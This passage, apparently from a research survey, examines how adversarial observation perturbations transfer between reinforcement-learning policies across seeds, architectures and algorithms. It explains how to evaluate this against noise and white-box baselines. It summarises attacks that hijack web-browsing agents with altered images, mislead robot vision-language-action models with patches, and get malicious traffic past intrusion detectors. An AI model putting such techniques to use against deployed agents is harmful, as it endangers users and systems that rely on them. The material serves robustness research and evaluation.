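For the second step, Korkmaz uses two methods from image classification. The Carlini–Wagner method minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's squared ℓ2 norm and a loss that falls as the action changes. The elastic-net method adds an ℓ1 penalty, which concentrates the perturbation on fewer pixels.

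Korkmaz calls v a high-sensitivity direction if adding it to every observation sharply lowers the expected return, while adding a random direction of the same length does not. The definition therefore includes the comparison with noise. Korkmaz defines it by return because of the problem with changed actions described above.

A policy can be very sensitive in one direction and tolerate nearly all others because two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. For a Pong observation with 28,224 values, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and any given v is typically about 1/168, or 0.006, so random noise barely moves the observation along v. Korkmaz proves a version of this for linear policies, in which each action's score is a weighted sum of the inputs. Under some conditions on the weights and the margins between actions, a push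 along the weights of a bad action makes the agent take that action in every state that matters, while a random push of equal length almost never changes its choice. This result is only a plausible analogy for deep networks.

By changing where v comes from and where it goes, the same procedure can test several kinds of transfer.

| Setting | Where the direction comes from | Which observations receive it |
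|---|---|---|
| Individual state | Each observation in turn | The same observation |
| Episode independent | One state of one episode | All those of another episode, same policy |
| Environment independent | One state of one game | All those of an episode in a different game |
| Algorithm independent | One state and the policy that played there | All those of a policy trained with a different algorithm |

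Only the algorithm-independent setting tests transfer between two policies for the same task, and only when both play the same game. Korkmaz also combines this setting with a change of game. The episode-independent setting involves a single policy, so it tests whether a direction carries over between states.

In the main experiments, which used double DQN (a DQN variant) on six games, the noise impact was between 0.03 and 0.08, with standard errors of up to 0.06. It was between 0.02 and 0.06 for policies that another algorithm had trained to resist perturbations, and at most 0.075 for four versions of double DQN in Pong. An impact of 0.1 under this protocol could therefore be little more than noise, but an impact of 0.5 could not.

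This is a harder test than the 2017 experiments. Huang's group computed a new perturbation for every frame, whereas Korkmaz's single pattern has to work on every frame of an episode that the attacker has not seen. A high impact is therefore strong evidence that the target is sensitive to the same direction, but a low impact is weaker evidence against transfer, because a perturbation recomputed for each frame might still have worked. Recomputing doesn't always do more harm, however. In the game James Bond, a fixed direction did more because it kept pushing the agent towards the same bad action.

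### A worked example in Pong

Suppose that a Pong policy has a clean score of 21 and that the worst possible score is −21. A perturbation computed on another policy lowers the score to 0. Its impact is

(21 − 0) / (21 − (−21)) = 21/42 = 0.50.

Random noise of the same size lowers the score to 10, an impact of 11/42 = 0.26. Only the difference between 0.50 and 0.26, which is 10/42 or 0.24, is evidence of transfer. Reporting the 0.50 alone would make transfer look about twice as strong as it was.

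The subtraction measures how much more harm the crafted perturbation did than an unaimed one. It doesn't divide the lost points into those lost to noise and those lost to transfer, because the two perturbations may cause the policy to miss different balls.

Whether the 0.24 means weak or nearly complete transfer depends on how much more damage a white-box attack does to the same target than noise does. If the white-box attack lowers the score to −21, its impact is 1.00, which is 0.74 more than that of noise. The transferred perturbation then keeps about a third (0.24/0.74) of the advantage that comes from knowing the target's weights. If the white-box attack only lowers the score to −2, its impact is 0.55, and the transferred perturbation keeps more than four fifths (0.24/0.29) of that advantage.

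Now suppose the target is fragile and noise alone lowers its score to −15, an impact of 0.86. A perturbation's impact can then exceed that of noise by at most 0.14, however well the perturbation transfers. This is why Inkawhich's group hardened their agents and Korkmaz kept κ small.

### What a sound comparison reports

The noise should match the perturbation in form as well as in size. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full ε, so uniform noise between −ε and ε, with a typical size of only 0.58ε, is too weak a control. Randomly adding or subtracting ε at each pixel matches FGSM in both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ2 norm. A perturbation that stays fixed for a whole episode should be compared with a random pattern that also stays fixed, because noise redrawn for every frame may partly average out.

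Noise also has to be tested on the same target agent as the attack. In *ARB4WM*, averaged over ten simulated control tasks, noise caused about a quarter of the loss that one white-box attack caused for the basic Dreamer agent, but nearly half for a variant called Dreamer-Pro. The benchmark reports noise results only alongside its white-box attacks, not its transferred ones. Under its Transfer Drop formula, noise alone would score between 0.18 and 0.40 on those ten tasks. The transfer experiment used a different set of tests, but these scores suggest that a drop of 0.55 should not be attributed to transfer alone.

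Noise and the white-box attack should both be scored over a range of budgets. The informative budgets are those where the white-box attack does clear damage and noise does not, because every attack fails at a very small budget and even noise succeeds at a very large one. The white-box attack must also be strong, or transfer will look more complete than it is. A multi-step attack that starts from a random point can get stuck, so *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) repeats it from five starting points and keeps the lowest success rate.

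Both the source and the target need several training runs. The path-finding study trained one method from three seeds. Average success under attack was almost identical, at 94.6%, 95.1% and 94.6%, but success in the worst attacked condition was 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%. With only one seed per method, a reader could easily mistake a gap of about 12 percentage points for a difference between methods.

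More evaluation episodes cannot replace more training runs. If Pong scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, the difference between two ten-episode averages has a standard error of about 2.7. The 10-point gap in the worked example would then be fairly reliable for that pair of policies, but it might disappear for another pair. *RoAd-RL* ran 115,200 evaluation episodes with three random seeds, but every seed used the same six trained agents.

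Finally, studies should report results for every pair of source and target policies. In the can task of *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, vanilla BC succeeded 72% of the time under noise. Perturbations from Diffusion Policy, which produces actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, reduced this to 1%. Those from implicit behaviour cloning, which scores candidate actions and picks the best, reduced it only to 47%. The average over the four other algorithms is about 30%, which is close to neither result. The study's table also includes pairs of policies trained independently with the same algorithm, which helps to separate the effect of changing the algorithm from that of retraining.

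## Does a perturbation still work on a policy from another training run?

A perturbation usually still works on a policy from another training run, but less well. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations from another run of the same algorithm did less damage than white-box attacks. The size of the difference matters to an attacker who knows everything about a target except its weights, and to an owner who hopes that retraining a policy will protect it. Later studies varied different things between the two runs, so it helps to know first what a new seed changes.

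### What changes with the seed

Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, identify five sources of randomness in training: the initial weights, the exploratory actions, the choice of stored experience for each update, any randomness in the environment, and the graphics processor, many of whose operations do not give exactly the same result twice. They wrote a version of DQN that controls all five, then let one source vary at a time, training five networks in each condition on the game Breakout for 20 million steps. Varying a single source could substantially affect how well the agents played. They describe a cascade in which a small early difference leads to different experience and then to different updates, making the two agents increasingly different.

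Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the effect of the initial weights from that of the experience. They trained pairs of double DQN agents with different initial weights on the same batches of experience in the same order. Only one agent in each pair, the active one, chose the actions that produced this experience.

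After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of the states that the active agent visited, averaged over 57 Atari games, so shared experience was not enough to produce similar policies. The passive agents generally played much worse, so most of these comparisons are not between two competent policies, which may well agree more often. Ostrovski and colleagues treat Pong as an outlier because many of the choices in it have no lasting consequence.

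They also observed informally that the two networks tended to assign similar values to the active agent's preferred action, but their values for the other actions were less closely related. Because FGSM works on the difference between the preferred action's value and the others, a perturbation that changes one network's choice of action could fail to change the other's, even if both networks assign the preferred action a similar value.

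### Different weights, same experience

The earliest transfer test in reinforcement learning also kept the experience the same. In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) trained a DQN on their own version of Pong against a scripted opponent. At regular intervals they copied the network and drew 100 random observations from its replay memory. For each observation, they computed a perturbation meant to make the network choose a randomly selected action other than its preferred one.

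The perturbations came from FGSM and from the Jacobian saliency map algorithm, which alters the few inputs that most influence the output. The saliency map algorithm always succeeded against the source network. With a fixed perturbation budget, FGSM's success rate fell by about one percentage point for every 100,000 observations of further training.

Behzadan and Munir then trained a second Q-network, with a similar architecture, on the same stored experience. More than 70% of the perturbations from either method also affected it. This shows that perturbations can still work when the initial weights change, but a new seed would also change the experience an agent gathers. In Szegedy and colleagues' digit experiments, the larger perturbations transferred far better between networks that shared training data than between networks that didn't, so the figure might be lower for two Pong agents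 that each gathered their own experience.

Behzadan and Munir counted effects on the second network's choice of action and did not test whether it lost more points. It is also unclear whether "affect" means that the network took the action the attacker intended or just a different action from the one it would otherwise have chosen. They report no noise baseline for this test. The agent needed about 1.5 million iterations to win roughly half its games, so some of the copies taken during training probably played badly, and a weak network with nearly tied action values might switch its choice under almost any disturbance. Sampling error is a smaller concern, at about 9 percentage points either way for a rate of 70% on 100 observations.

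Behaviour cloning allows a better-controlled version of the same test, because changing the seed doesn't change the demonstrations. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* applied perturbations from one policy to independently trained policies of the same type. Each perturbation was a single pattern applied to every observation, with no pixel changed by more than 0.0625. The study also measured white-box attacks and random noise, so we can calculate how much of the white-box attack's advantage over noise remained when the perturbation was applied to a policy from another training run. The table gives this share for four types of policy, including the transformer-based VQ-BET.

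| Policy | Lifting a cube | Moving a can | Fitting a square nut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla BC | 25% | 97% | 89% |
| LSTM-GMM | 44% | 45% | 100% |
| Diffusion Policy | 6% | 100% | 88% |
| VQ-BET | 0% | 68% | 88% |

For vanilla BC in the lifting task, success was 100% under noise, 77% under a perturbation from another training run and 7% under a white-box attack. Relative to noise, the transferred perturbation lowered success by 23 percentage points, about a quarter of the white-box attack's 93-point drop.

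The advantage evidently depended heavily on the task, since most of it disappeared in the lifting task but nearly all of it survived in the nut task. Some of the high shares may reflect a floor effect, however, as in the 2017 ℓ1 experiments. The can and nut tasks tolerate only smaller errors in the robot's movements, and white-box attacks reduced success there to between 0% and 5%. The lifting results don't have this problem for most of the policies, but they are noisy, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points for the vanilla BC result.

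### When each agent gathers its own experience

Inkawhich and colleagues tested whether perturbations transfer between separate training runs of the same algorithm. The surrogate and target policies had different initial weights and learned from different experience. The researchers applied one-step perturbations from the surrogates to their noise-hardened DQN and PPO agents in four Atari games, under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits.

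The surrogates' perturbations lowered the agents' scores, so they transferred between training runs. Simple fragility is an unlikely explanation because the agents had been hardened. The size of the effect is hard to state because the scores appear only in plots. Without a white-box attack for comparison, the results also don't show how much effectiveness the perturbations lost in transfer.

They also trained an "imitator", a network that learns to predict the target's actions from recordings of its play. The imitator learns from states that the target visited, whereas a surrogate learns from states that it reached itself. The two were comparable as sources of perturbations in all four games. This suggests that different experience is not the main obstacle to transfer, since the imitator should otherwise have been the better source. The evidence is tentative because the imitator had a smaller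 network than the target and a different training objective, either of which could have cancelled out an advantage from shared experience.

The surrogate was also useful for choosing when to attack. In a further experiment, the attacker perturbed an observation only if the gap between the surrogate's highest and lowest action preferences exceeded a threshold, since a large gap suggests that the choice of action matters. This worked better than a method that estimated the important moments without access to the environment. The surrogate attack also used stronger gradients, so the better timing may not account for all of the difference. Still, an attacker could plausibly use an agent from another run to judge when the target is vulnerable, as well as how to perturb it.

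### One step or several

Inkawhich and colleagues expected an iterative attack to do better than the one-step version. They tried one that takes several small steps and keeps a running direction g, updated at each step by

g ← μ · g + ∇ₓJ / ‖∇ₓJ‖₁,

where μ sets how much of the previous direction carries over. This momentum is supposed to keep the perturbation from following every local irregularity of the source network. In image classification it had been introduced partly to combat overfitting to the source. Against the Atari agents, however, its performance was unimpressive compared with that of the one-step attack.

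They attribute this to the extra steps tailoring the perturbation to the source policy. A single step follows the slope of the loss at the original observation, and that slope may be similar for both policies. Later steps move towards a nearby peak in the source policy's loss, but the target policy's loss may not peak in the same place. They argue that this is a bigger problem in reinforcement learning than in classification, because agents that gather their own experience are more likely to develop differently shaped decision boundaries.

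This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment does not isolate it. Measuring the damage to both policies after every step could do so. If the perturbation overfits to the source, the damage would keep growing there while levelling off or shrinking on the target. A badly chosen step size would probably weaken the attack on both.

Iterative perturbations can transfer in other settings. *ARB4WM* tested transfer between variants of the Dreamer agent using an iterative momentum attack, and found that success depended on what the attack tried to change. Attacks on the agent's value predictions or on the randomness of its policy transferred best on average, while an attack on the consistency of its internal model of the environment transferred worst. These results do not contradict the Atari finding, because the benchmark did not compare these attacks with one-step attacks in its transfer tests,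 and its agents differed in type as well as in training run. They do suggest that transfer depends on more than the number of steps.

### Perturbations designed not to transfer

Some perturbations work on one training run but fail on others, and researchers can search for them. Tekgul and Asokan (2023) did this in *FLARE* to identify stolen policies. They looked for a perturbation that would fool a policy and its copies but would not have the same effect on policies trained independently for the same game.

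They worked with Pong and Ms. Pac-Man and three algorithms (A2C, DQN and PPO). For each of the six combinations they trained one "victim" and five more policies with the same algorithm and architecture. They then looked for masks, fixed patterns that change no input by more than 0.05, which increased

(the victim's loss) − (the average loss of the other policies).

The second term includes a policy only on observations where it and the victim would normally choose the same action. A successful mask therefore changes the victim's action but not those of the other policies.

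Tekgul and Asokan tested the masks by measuring action agreement, the share of perturbed observations on which two policies choose the same action. Agreement between the victim and an exact copy was almost 1 in most cases. Average agreement with the five independent policies stayed below 0.5 for every combination, although one or two masks occasionally exceeded that. These five policies were used to make the masks, so the low agreement partly reflects the method, but average agreement was also below 0.5 for ten policies per victim that were not used to make them.

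Fine-tuning a policy removed much less of the shared weakness than training a new one from scratch. When Tekgul and Asokan trained copies of the Pong victims for another 200 episodes, average agreement was still 0.94 for A2C, 0.90 for DQN and 0.88 for PPO. An owner who responds to an attack by fine-tuning the policy may therefore keep a vulnerability that retraining from scratch would have removed. The Ms. Pac-Man results are harder to interpret, because fine-tuning made the DQN and PPO policies play much worse.

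A separate test used ordinary masks, made without the second term, so that nothing discouraged transfer. This test is the closest thing to a comparison across seeds for each algorithm. The table shows the average agreement between the source policy and other independently trained policies, at the same limit of 0.05.

| Algorithm | Pong | Ms. Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| DQN | 0.01 | 0.26 |
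| PPO | 0.56 | 0.10 |

The differences are large, but agreement does not measure harm. A mask could ruin both games by pushing two DQN policies into different bad actions, and agreement would be near zero. It could also do no harm and leave agreement high, if both policies still chose the same sensible action. Based on these figures, an attacker who wants a *particular* wrong action cannot count on getting it from a policy from another training run. The 0.56 for PPO in Pong had a standard deviation of 0.36, so even there some masks produced close agreement and others very little.

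### Recordings from another policy

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests a different kind of transfer between training runs. The targets are policies trained to earn reward while obeying a safety limit, such as staying inside a corridor. The attacker has 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and can train in a matching environment, but cannot query the target to build the attack. The paper measures harm by safety cost, which mostly counts the steps on which the target breaks its limit.

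The attacker builds three models. A constraint model c learns to tell the states in the recordings from those reached by a policy that the attacker is training. That policy becomes the surrogate, π. A dynamics model f learns from the recordings how an action changes the next observation. For each observation o, the attacker then looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

c( f( o, π(o + δ) ) ).

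The attacker searches for a change to the observation that would make the surrogate take an action leading to a state the safe policy does not reach. The search takes 25 small gradient steps.

In their main experiments, Fan and colleagues used recordings from the target policy itself. They then replaced these with recordings from a donor, a policy trained independently for the same task. They tested 11 donor–target pairs at three budgets each, for a total of 33 comparisons across four simulated driving and drone tasks. The median safety cost with the donor's recordings was 1.03 times the cost with the target's own, so recordings of another safe policy were typically as useful to an attacker as recordings of the target.

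Fan and colleagues transferred the *objective* of the attack between training runs, meaning a learned estimate of which states are unsafe, along with the models needed to pursue it. They never computed a perturbation on the donor. Whichever recordings they used, the gradients came from the attacker's surrogate, and the attack had to transfer from there to the target. The 103% figure therefore does not show that a finished perturbation keeps its strength on a new policy.

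Some attacks also failed, which the median does not show. Attacks based on the target's own recordings beat random noise in only 19 of the 33 comparisons, and those based on a donor's beat it in 25. A ratio near 1 is weaker evidence of transfer where neither attack outperforms noise. On the CarRun task, where unsafe steps were very rare, the targets' own recordings did not produce a working attack. Exchanging recordings between two policies raised the cost from 4.9 to 102.4 for one target and from 0.0 to 129.8 for the other. The most consistent evidence comes from CarCircle, where the two versions of the attack differed by at most 12.5 in all 12 comparisons.

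A test on a small physical robot comes closer to measuring how much less effective an attack is without access to the target's weights. Fan's group ran the same attacks using gradients from the target and from the surrogate. They measured the effect as the percentage of a driving segment that the robot spent breaking its limits or lost by leaving the track.

| Attack | Target's gradients | Surrogate's gradients |
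|---|---|---|
| Maximise the change in action | 83.9% | 34.7% |
| Steer towards unsafe states | 81.9% | 65.2% |

Random noise reduced performance by 8.0%. When transferred, the first attack kept about a third of its advantage over random noise, and the second kept about three quarters. The two were almost equally damaging with full access, so a white-box test alone would not have revealed the difference. The white-box results come from only five segments each, and the surrogate differed from the target in how it was trained as well as in its seed. Even so, the comparison fits the *ARB4WM* finding that the choice of objective affects how well an attack transfers.

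### How large is the loss from a new seed?

No study has answered this question well for reinforcement learning. Few studies publish results for each pair of training runs, and the closest ones measure something else. Tekgul and Asokan report agreement between actions rather than lost return. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) uses a suitable design, testing each of five independently trained PPO agents against attacks computed on the other four. But those attacks change the environment's starting state rather than the agent's observation, and the study averages the scores over all five agents.

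A study of a classifier gives a clearer number. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika, a network that Gmail used to identify the type of an attached file and send it to the right malware scanner. With access to the weights, they could make Magika misidentify 90% of files by changing five bytes. When they computed the changes on a model trained from a different seed, changing ten bytes succeeded only 35% of the time.

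This loss is large for two models with the same architecture and similar training data. In the 2017 Atari experiments, by contrast, perturbations that changed a few pixels transferred unusually well. The limit on changed bytes does not obviously explain the loss, because ten bytes was twice what the white-box attack needed for 90% of files. However, Nasr and colleagues found that changing more bytes made up for some of the loss.

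The attacker could also recover much of the success rate lost in transfer by training more models. Nasr's group chose byte changes that raised the average loss across several networks with different seeds, which favours weaknesses the networks share. One additional model helped noticeably, and with more, the success rate approached that of the white-box attack. Huang's and Inkawhich's groups used one source policy at a time, so their results may understate what an attacker with several training runs could do.

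The fall from 90% to 35% between the two classifiers is not a reliable guide to game scores. Transfer could be weaker between reinforcement learning agents because they gather different experience. But even weak transfer could affect the score, because an attacker gets hundreds of chances in a game of Pong and only one with a file. A perturbation that changes the target's action on only a third of its observations could still make the target lose if some of those changes come as the ball reaches the paddle.

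## Does a perturbation still work on a different network architecture?

Two training runs of the same algorithm normally use the same network architecture, but an attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture has to guess it. The source policy may then have fewer layers than the target, or different kinds of layers. In the few tests on policies trained by reinforcement learning, perturbations still worked after modest changes of architecture, but those tests don't establish how much weaker they became. Studies of larger models trained on demonstrations or on text and images give clearer numbers. In those studies, perturbations lost anywhere from almost none to almost all of their effect, depending on the attack and on which parts the two networks share.

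### What counts as a different architecture

The simplest architectural changes are to depth (the number of layers) and width (the number of units in each layer). Others change how information moves through the network. A recurrent layer carries a memory from one observation to the next, so the policy's action can depend on earlier frames. An attention layer, the main component of a transformer, computes how relevant parts of the input are to each other and combines them accordingly. A dueling network splits into two streams before the output, one for the value of the state and one for the advantage of each action.

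Policies with different architectures usually also differ in learning algorithm or training objective. DQN and PPO, for instance, need different outputs, so switching between them changes at least the output layer. In the behaviour-cloning experiments described earlier, LSTM-GMM is recurrent and VQ-BET uses a transformer, but they also have different training objectives. If a perturbation fails to transfer between them, either the architecture or the objective could be the reason.

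The name "prioritised dueling double DQN" can be confusing because only "dueling" describes the network architecture. "Double" and "prioritised" describe how the agent is trained. Double DQN uses two copies of the network to compute the training target, one to pick the next action and the other to value it, which reduces DQN's tendency to overestimate the value of actions. Prioritised replay makes the agent learn more often from experiences that it predicted badly.

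### Four versions of double DQN in Pong

Korkmaz computed a perturbation direction on a double DQN with prioritised replay and a dueling network, then tested it in Pong on the four versions of double DQN that have both, either or neither of these additions. As before, the same direction was applied to every frame, and an impact of 1 means the worst possible score.

| Target | What differs from the source | Gaussian noise | Direction from Pong | Direction from another game |
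|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double DQN | Architecture and replay | 0.002 | 1.0 | 0.995 |
| With prioritised replay | Architecture | 0.075 | 1.0 | 0.985 |
| With dueling network | Replay | 0.036 | 1.0 | 0.966 |
| With both | Neither | 0.041 | 1.0 | 0.981 |

The perturbation clearly transferred, since noise of the same size had almost no effect. Korkmaz concludes that the policies' weaknesses do not depend on architecture. That conclusion goes well beyond this evidence, because the second row is the only one where just the architecture changes.

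The change in that row is also smaller than it looks. A dueling network calculates its action values as

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − (the average of A(s, b) over all actions b).

To choose an action, the policy only compares these values with one another. V(s) and the average are the same for every action, so they cancel:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = A(s, a) − A(s, b).

After training, the value stream therefore doesn't affect which actions the policy chooses. The policy acts like an ordinary network made up of the shared layers and the advantage stream. The split can still change what those layers learn, but moving an attack from a dueling network to an ordinary one is a much smaller change than moving it to a recurrent network or a transformer.

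The table also can't be used to rank the architectures, because every perturbation from Pong reached the maximum impact. Even directions from a different game came within 0.034 of the maximum. These Pong policies were evidently so easy to mislead that a perturbation could have lost much of its strength in transfer and still have ruined the score. A difference between architectures would be easier to detect in other games. In Korkmaz's main experiments, a direction computed with the elastic-net method on one episode had an impact of 0.52 on another episode of the same policy in TimePilot, and 0.76 in BankHeist. Repeating the four-way test in those games might show whether the dueling design matters. All four target policies also learned action values, so the result does not extend to policy-gradient methods.

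### Intrusion detectors of different sizes

A more recent test comes from network security, where intrusion detectors classify network connections, or flows, as benign or malicious. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability*, used a universal perturbation to attack detectors trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker applies the same change to every malicious flow so that the detector labels it benign. They measured success by the false negative rate, the share of malicious flows that the detector misses.

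Traffic data restrict an attacker in ways that pixels do not. A pixel can take any brightness between black and white whatever its neighbours do, but the features of a flow depend on one another. Merzouk (2024), in *A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection*, lists four ways in which a perturbed flow can be invalid:

- a value falls outside its possible range;
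- a feature that must be 0 or 1 takes a value in between;
- the flow belongs to two exclusive categories at once, such as two protocols;
- related features contradict each other.

Zhang's group dealt with this by dividing the 76 features of the CICIDS2018 traffic dataset into three groups. The attacker may change five of them directly: the number of packets in each direction, their total size in each direction, and the duration of the flow. In practice this could mean padding packets, splitting them or delaying them. Eight more features follow from those five by formula, and the other 63 stay fixed. For example,

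forward packets per second = forward packets × 10⁶ / duration in microseconds.

A flow that sends 10 packets in two seconds has a rate of 5 per second. If the attacker stretches those 10 packets over four seconds, the rate must fall to 2.5 per second. An attack that changed each feature independently, as if it were a pixel in an image, could lengthen the flow and raise the rate at the same time, producing a record that no real traffic could match.

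Zhang and colleagues tested transfer between four detectors. DQN-4-64 has four hidden layers of 64 units, DQN-6-128 has six hidden layers of 128 units, and the PPO and A2C detectors have the same hidden layers as DQN-4-64. They crafted a perturbation on each detector and applied it to the others, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.15 on features scaled from 0 to 1. The following table shows how each source detector differs from its target.

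| Source | DQN-4-64 | DQN-6-128 | PPO-4-64 | A2C-4-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN-4-64 | – | Size | Algorithm | Algorithm |
| DQN-6-128 | Size | – | Both | Both |
| PPO-4-64 | Algorithm | Both | – | Algorithm |
| A2C-4-64 | Algorithm | Both | Algorithm | – |

Zhang and colleagues describe the attack's performance on other detectors as "decent" in one place and its transferability as "strong" in another. Either word supports the claim that the attack transfers, but not a specific effect size. Only two of the twelve transfers isolate network size, one in each direction between the two DQN detectors. The larger network has more than five times as many weights as the smaller one (about 92,700 against 17,500), but both are plain stacks of fully connected layers.

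The paper also leaves uncertain how much of the damage depends on the direction of the perturbation, because it compares its attack with other crafted perturbations and not with random noise. This omission matters more here than it would in Pong, because the √n advantage of a well-aimed perturbation over noise is only about 2.2, compared with 168 for a Pong observation. The figure of 2.2 takes n as the five features that are free to change and ignores the eight that follow from them.

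The small number of free features may also make transfer easier. Two random directions in five dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.45 in absolute value, compared with 0.006 for a Pong observation, so perturbations from two unrelated detectors could overlap considerably by chance. They might also agree because both detectors learned the same real difference between malicious and benign flows. For example, if malicious flows tend to be shorter, lengthening them would make them look benign to any competent detector.

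These detectors are also unusual reinforcement learning policies. In an earlier study, *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a DQN on the same dataset. They draw flows at random, so the detector's decision about one flow doesn't affect which flow comes next. They also set the discount factor to 0.001, so the next reward counts for a thousandth of the current one. Both choices bring the task close to ordinary classification. Two detectors trained this way learn from the same data, so the result doesn't reflect the differences in experience that could weaken transfer between game-playing policies.

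### A larger network can be a weaker target

Changing the architecture can also change how easily a policy fails under any attack. Merzouk measured this with white-box attacks on intrusion detectors with one to eight hidden layers of 32 to 256 units, training each configuration 70 times. The table shows the average false negative rates for detectors with 256 units per layer under FGSM with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, on traffic from the UNSW-NB15 dataset.

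| Algorithm | One hidden layer | Eight hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 99% | 67% |
| TRPO | 10% | 87% |

Extra layers made the TRPO detectors far more vulnerable and the DQN detectors less vulnerable. Merzouk attributes much of the variation to how well each network fits its training data. Networks that are too large for the task memorise that data and become sensitive to small changes, although this does not explain every result. The attacks could alter every feature, so their success rates might be lower on real traffic.

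A transferred perturbation might do more harm to an eight-layer TRPO detector than to a one-layer detector simply because the eight-layer detector is fragile. A fair comparison needs noise and white-box tests on every target architecture.

### Robot policies that learned from demonstrations

*VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that design. It studied vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn a camera image and a written instruction into a robot's movements. These policies learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. The perturbation was a visible patch covering 5% of the image, so the results concern large changes to a small area.

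The study used three models that represent actions differently. OpenVLA divides movements into discrete units and predicts them much as a language model predicts words. UniVLA predicts a compressed code for actions, which it learned from video. CronusVLA takes in several frames and outputs continuous movements. Each model had four versions, each trained on a different set of simulated tasks.

Fu's group computed patches on one version of OpenVLA and tested them on the other eleven policies, running 500 episodes on each. The strongest earlier attack in their comparison, UADA, tries to push the robot's movements as far as possible from the correct ones. The table shows failure rates averaged over the versions of each model, excluding the source policy.

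| Patch | OpenVLA | UniVLA | CronusVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 5.1% | 8.3% |
| Random noise | 33.5% | 6.9% | 9.6% |
| UADA | 96.2% | 18.4% | 12.7% |
| VLA-Hijack | 99.9% | 73.6% | 21.1% |

UADA transferred almost perfectly between versions of OpenVLA, even though they were trained on different tasks. On other architectures, it raised the failure rate only slightly above the rate under noise, by about 11 percentage points on UniVLA and about 3 on CronusVLA. Testing only on OpenVLA would have made the attack seem to transfer much more widely than it does.

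VLA-Hijack did much better on UniVLA because its objective targets the image features inside the network instead of the action output. The attack optimises the patch so that the features around the real robot arm differ from their normal values and the patch's own features resemble those of an arm. Fu and colleagues argue that any such model must locate its own arm before planning a movement, so a false arm should mislead all of them. The false arm is similar to the false ball in Pong.

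They also computed patches on UniVLA itself, so we can calculate how much of the white-box advantage over noise remained when the patches came from OpenVLA.

| UniVLA version | Noise | Patch from OpenVLA | White-box patch | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 3.8% | 88.2% | 96.0% | 92% |
| Object | 9.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Goal | 6.6% | 25.2% | 63.8% | 33% |
| Long | 7.4% | 80.8% | 96.0% | 83% |

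For three of the four versions, the change of architecture reduced the attack's success only slightly. The Goal version was an exception, and its white-box failure rate is not an upper limit, since a patch from the Object version made it fail more often, 78% of the time. CronusVLA failed only 8% to 28% of the time under patches from the other two models. Without a white-box attack on CronusVLA, it is unclear whether patches transfer poorly to it or whether it is hard to fool with any patch.

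The number of optimisation steps also mattered. On other architectures, the earlier attacks stopped improving after about 100 steps, while VLA-Hijack continued to improve over the full 500. Inkawhich and colleagues had suspected that extra steps tailor a perturbation to its source model. These results suggest that extra steps soon stop helping against another model if they target the source model's way of encoding actions, but can go on helping if they target something both models need to recognise.

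### Shared visual encoders

Many large models reuse an existing visual encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into features, so two models with different names may process images in much the same way. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested patches on three driving models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. Transfer was stronger, in both directions, between models whose encoders came from CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. Transfer also depended on direction. LeapVAD produced the most transferable patches, and Dolphins was the most vulnerable to patches from other models. The patches were designed for roadside structures, so they would alter the scene itself as well as the observation.

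*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) reports an even sharper contrast for agents that operate a web browser. The attack used altered images to make an agent carry out the attacker's chosen command. It succeeded 81% to 94% of the time between closely related models, which largely share their encoders and image preprocessing, but only 4.5% to 24% of the time between different architectures. For instance, a perturbation made on Phi-3 Vision worked on Phi-3.5 Vision in 88% of cases but on LLaVA v1.5 in only 4.5%.

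These web and driving agents build on pretrained vision-language models and differ greatly from a small network that learned Pong from reward. Related models also share much of their training, so the encoder may not explain the whole gap. Despite the low success rates, the perturbations made the attacker's command more likely on every target, even those with unrelated architectures, though often not likely enough for the agent to choose it. An attack that only needed to cause any mistake, rather than one particular action, might have transferred better.

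## Does a perturbation still work on a policy trained with another algorithm?

In 2017, Huang and colleagues found that perturbations lost more of their effect when transferred between algorithms than between training runs of the same algorithm. Later studies tested more pairs of algorithms, and their results vary widely, even for a single pair. In Pong, one attack computed on an A2C policy left a PPO policy's score almost unchanged at 20.3, while another lowered it to −19.0. How well a perturbation transfers therefore depends on the attack as well as the two algorithms.

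### Two kinds of double DQN

The smallest change of algorithm measured so far is between two versions of double DQN. Korkmaz computed perturbation directions on ordinary double DQN policies and added them to the observations of policies trained with SA-DDQN. Zhang, Chen and colleagues developed SA-DDQN from their formal account of observation perturbations. It adds a penalty to double DQN training to make small changes to the observation less likely to change the preferred action.

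As before, Korkmaz added a single direction to every frame of an episode. The table shows the impact on the SA-DDQN policy. An impact of 1 means the policy got the worst possible score.

| Game | Gaussian noise | Direction from the same game | Direction from another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 0.023 | 0.397 | 0.546 |
| BankHeist | 0.061 | 0.758 | 0.241 |
| Pong | 0.019 | 1.0 | 0.659 |

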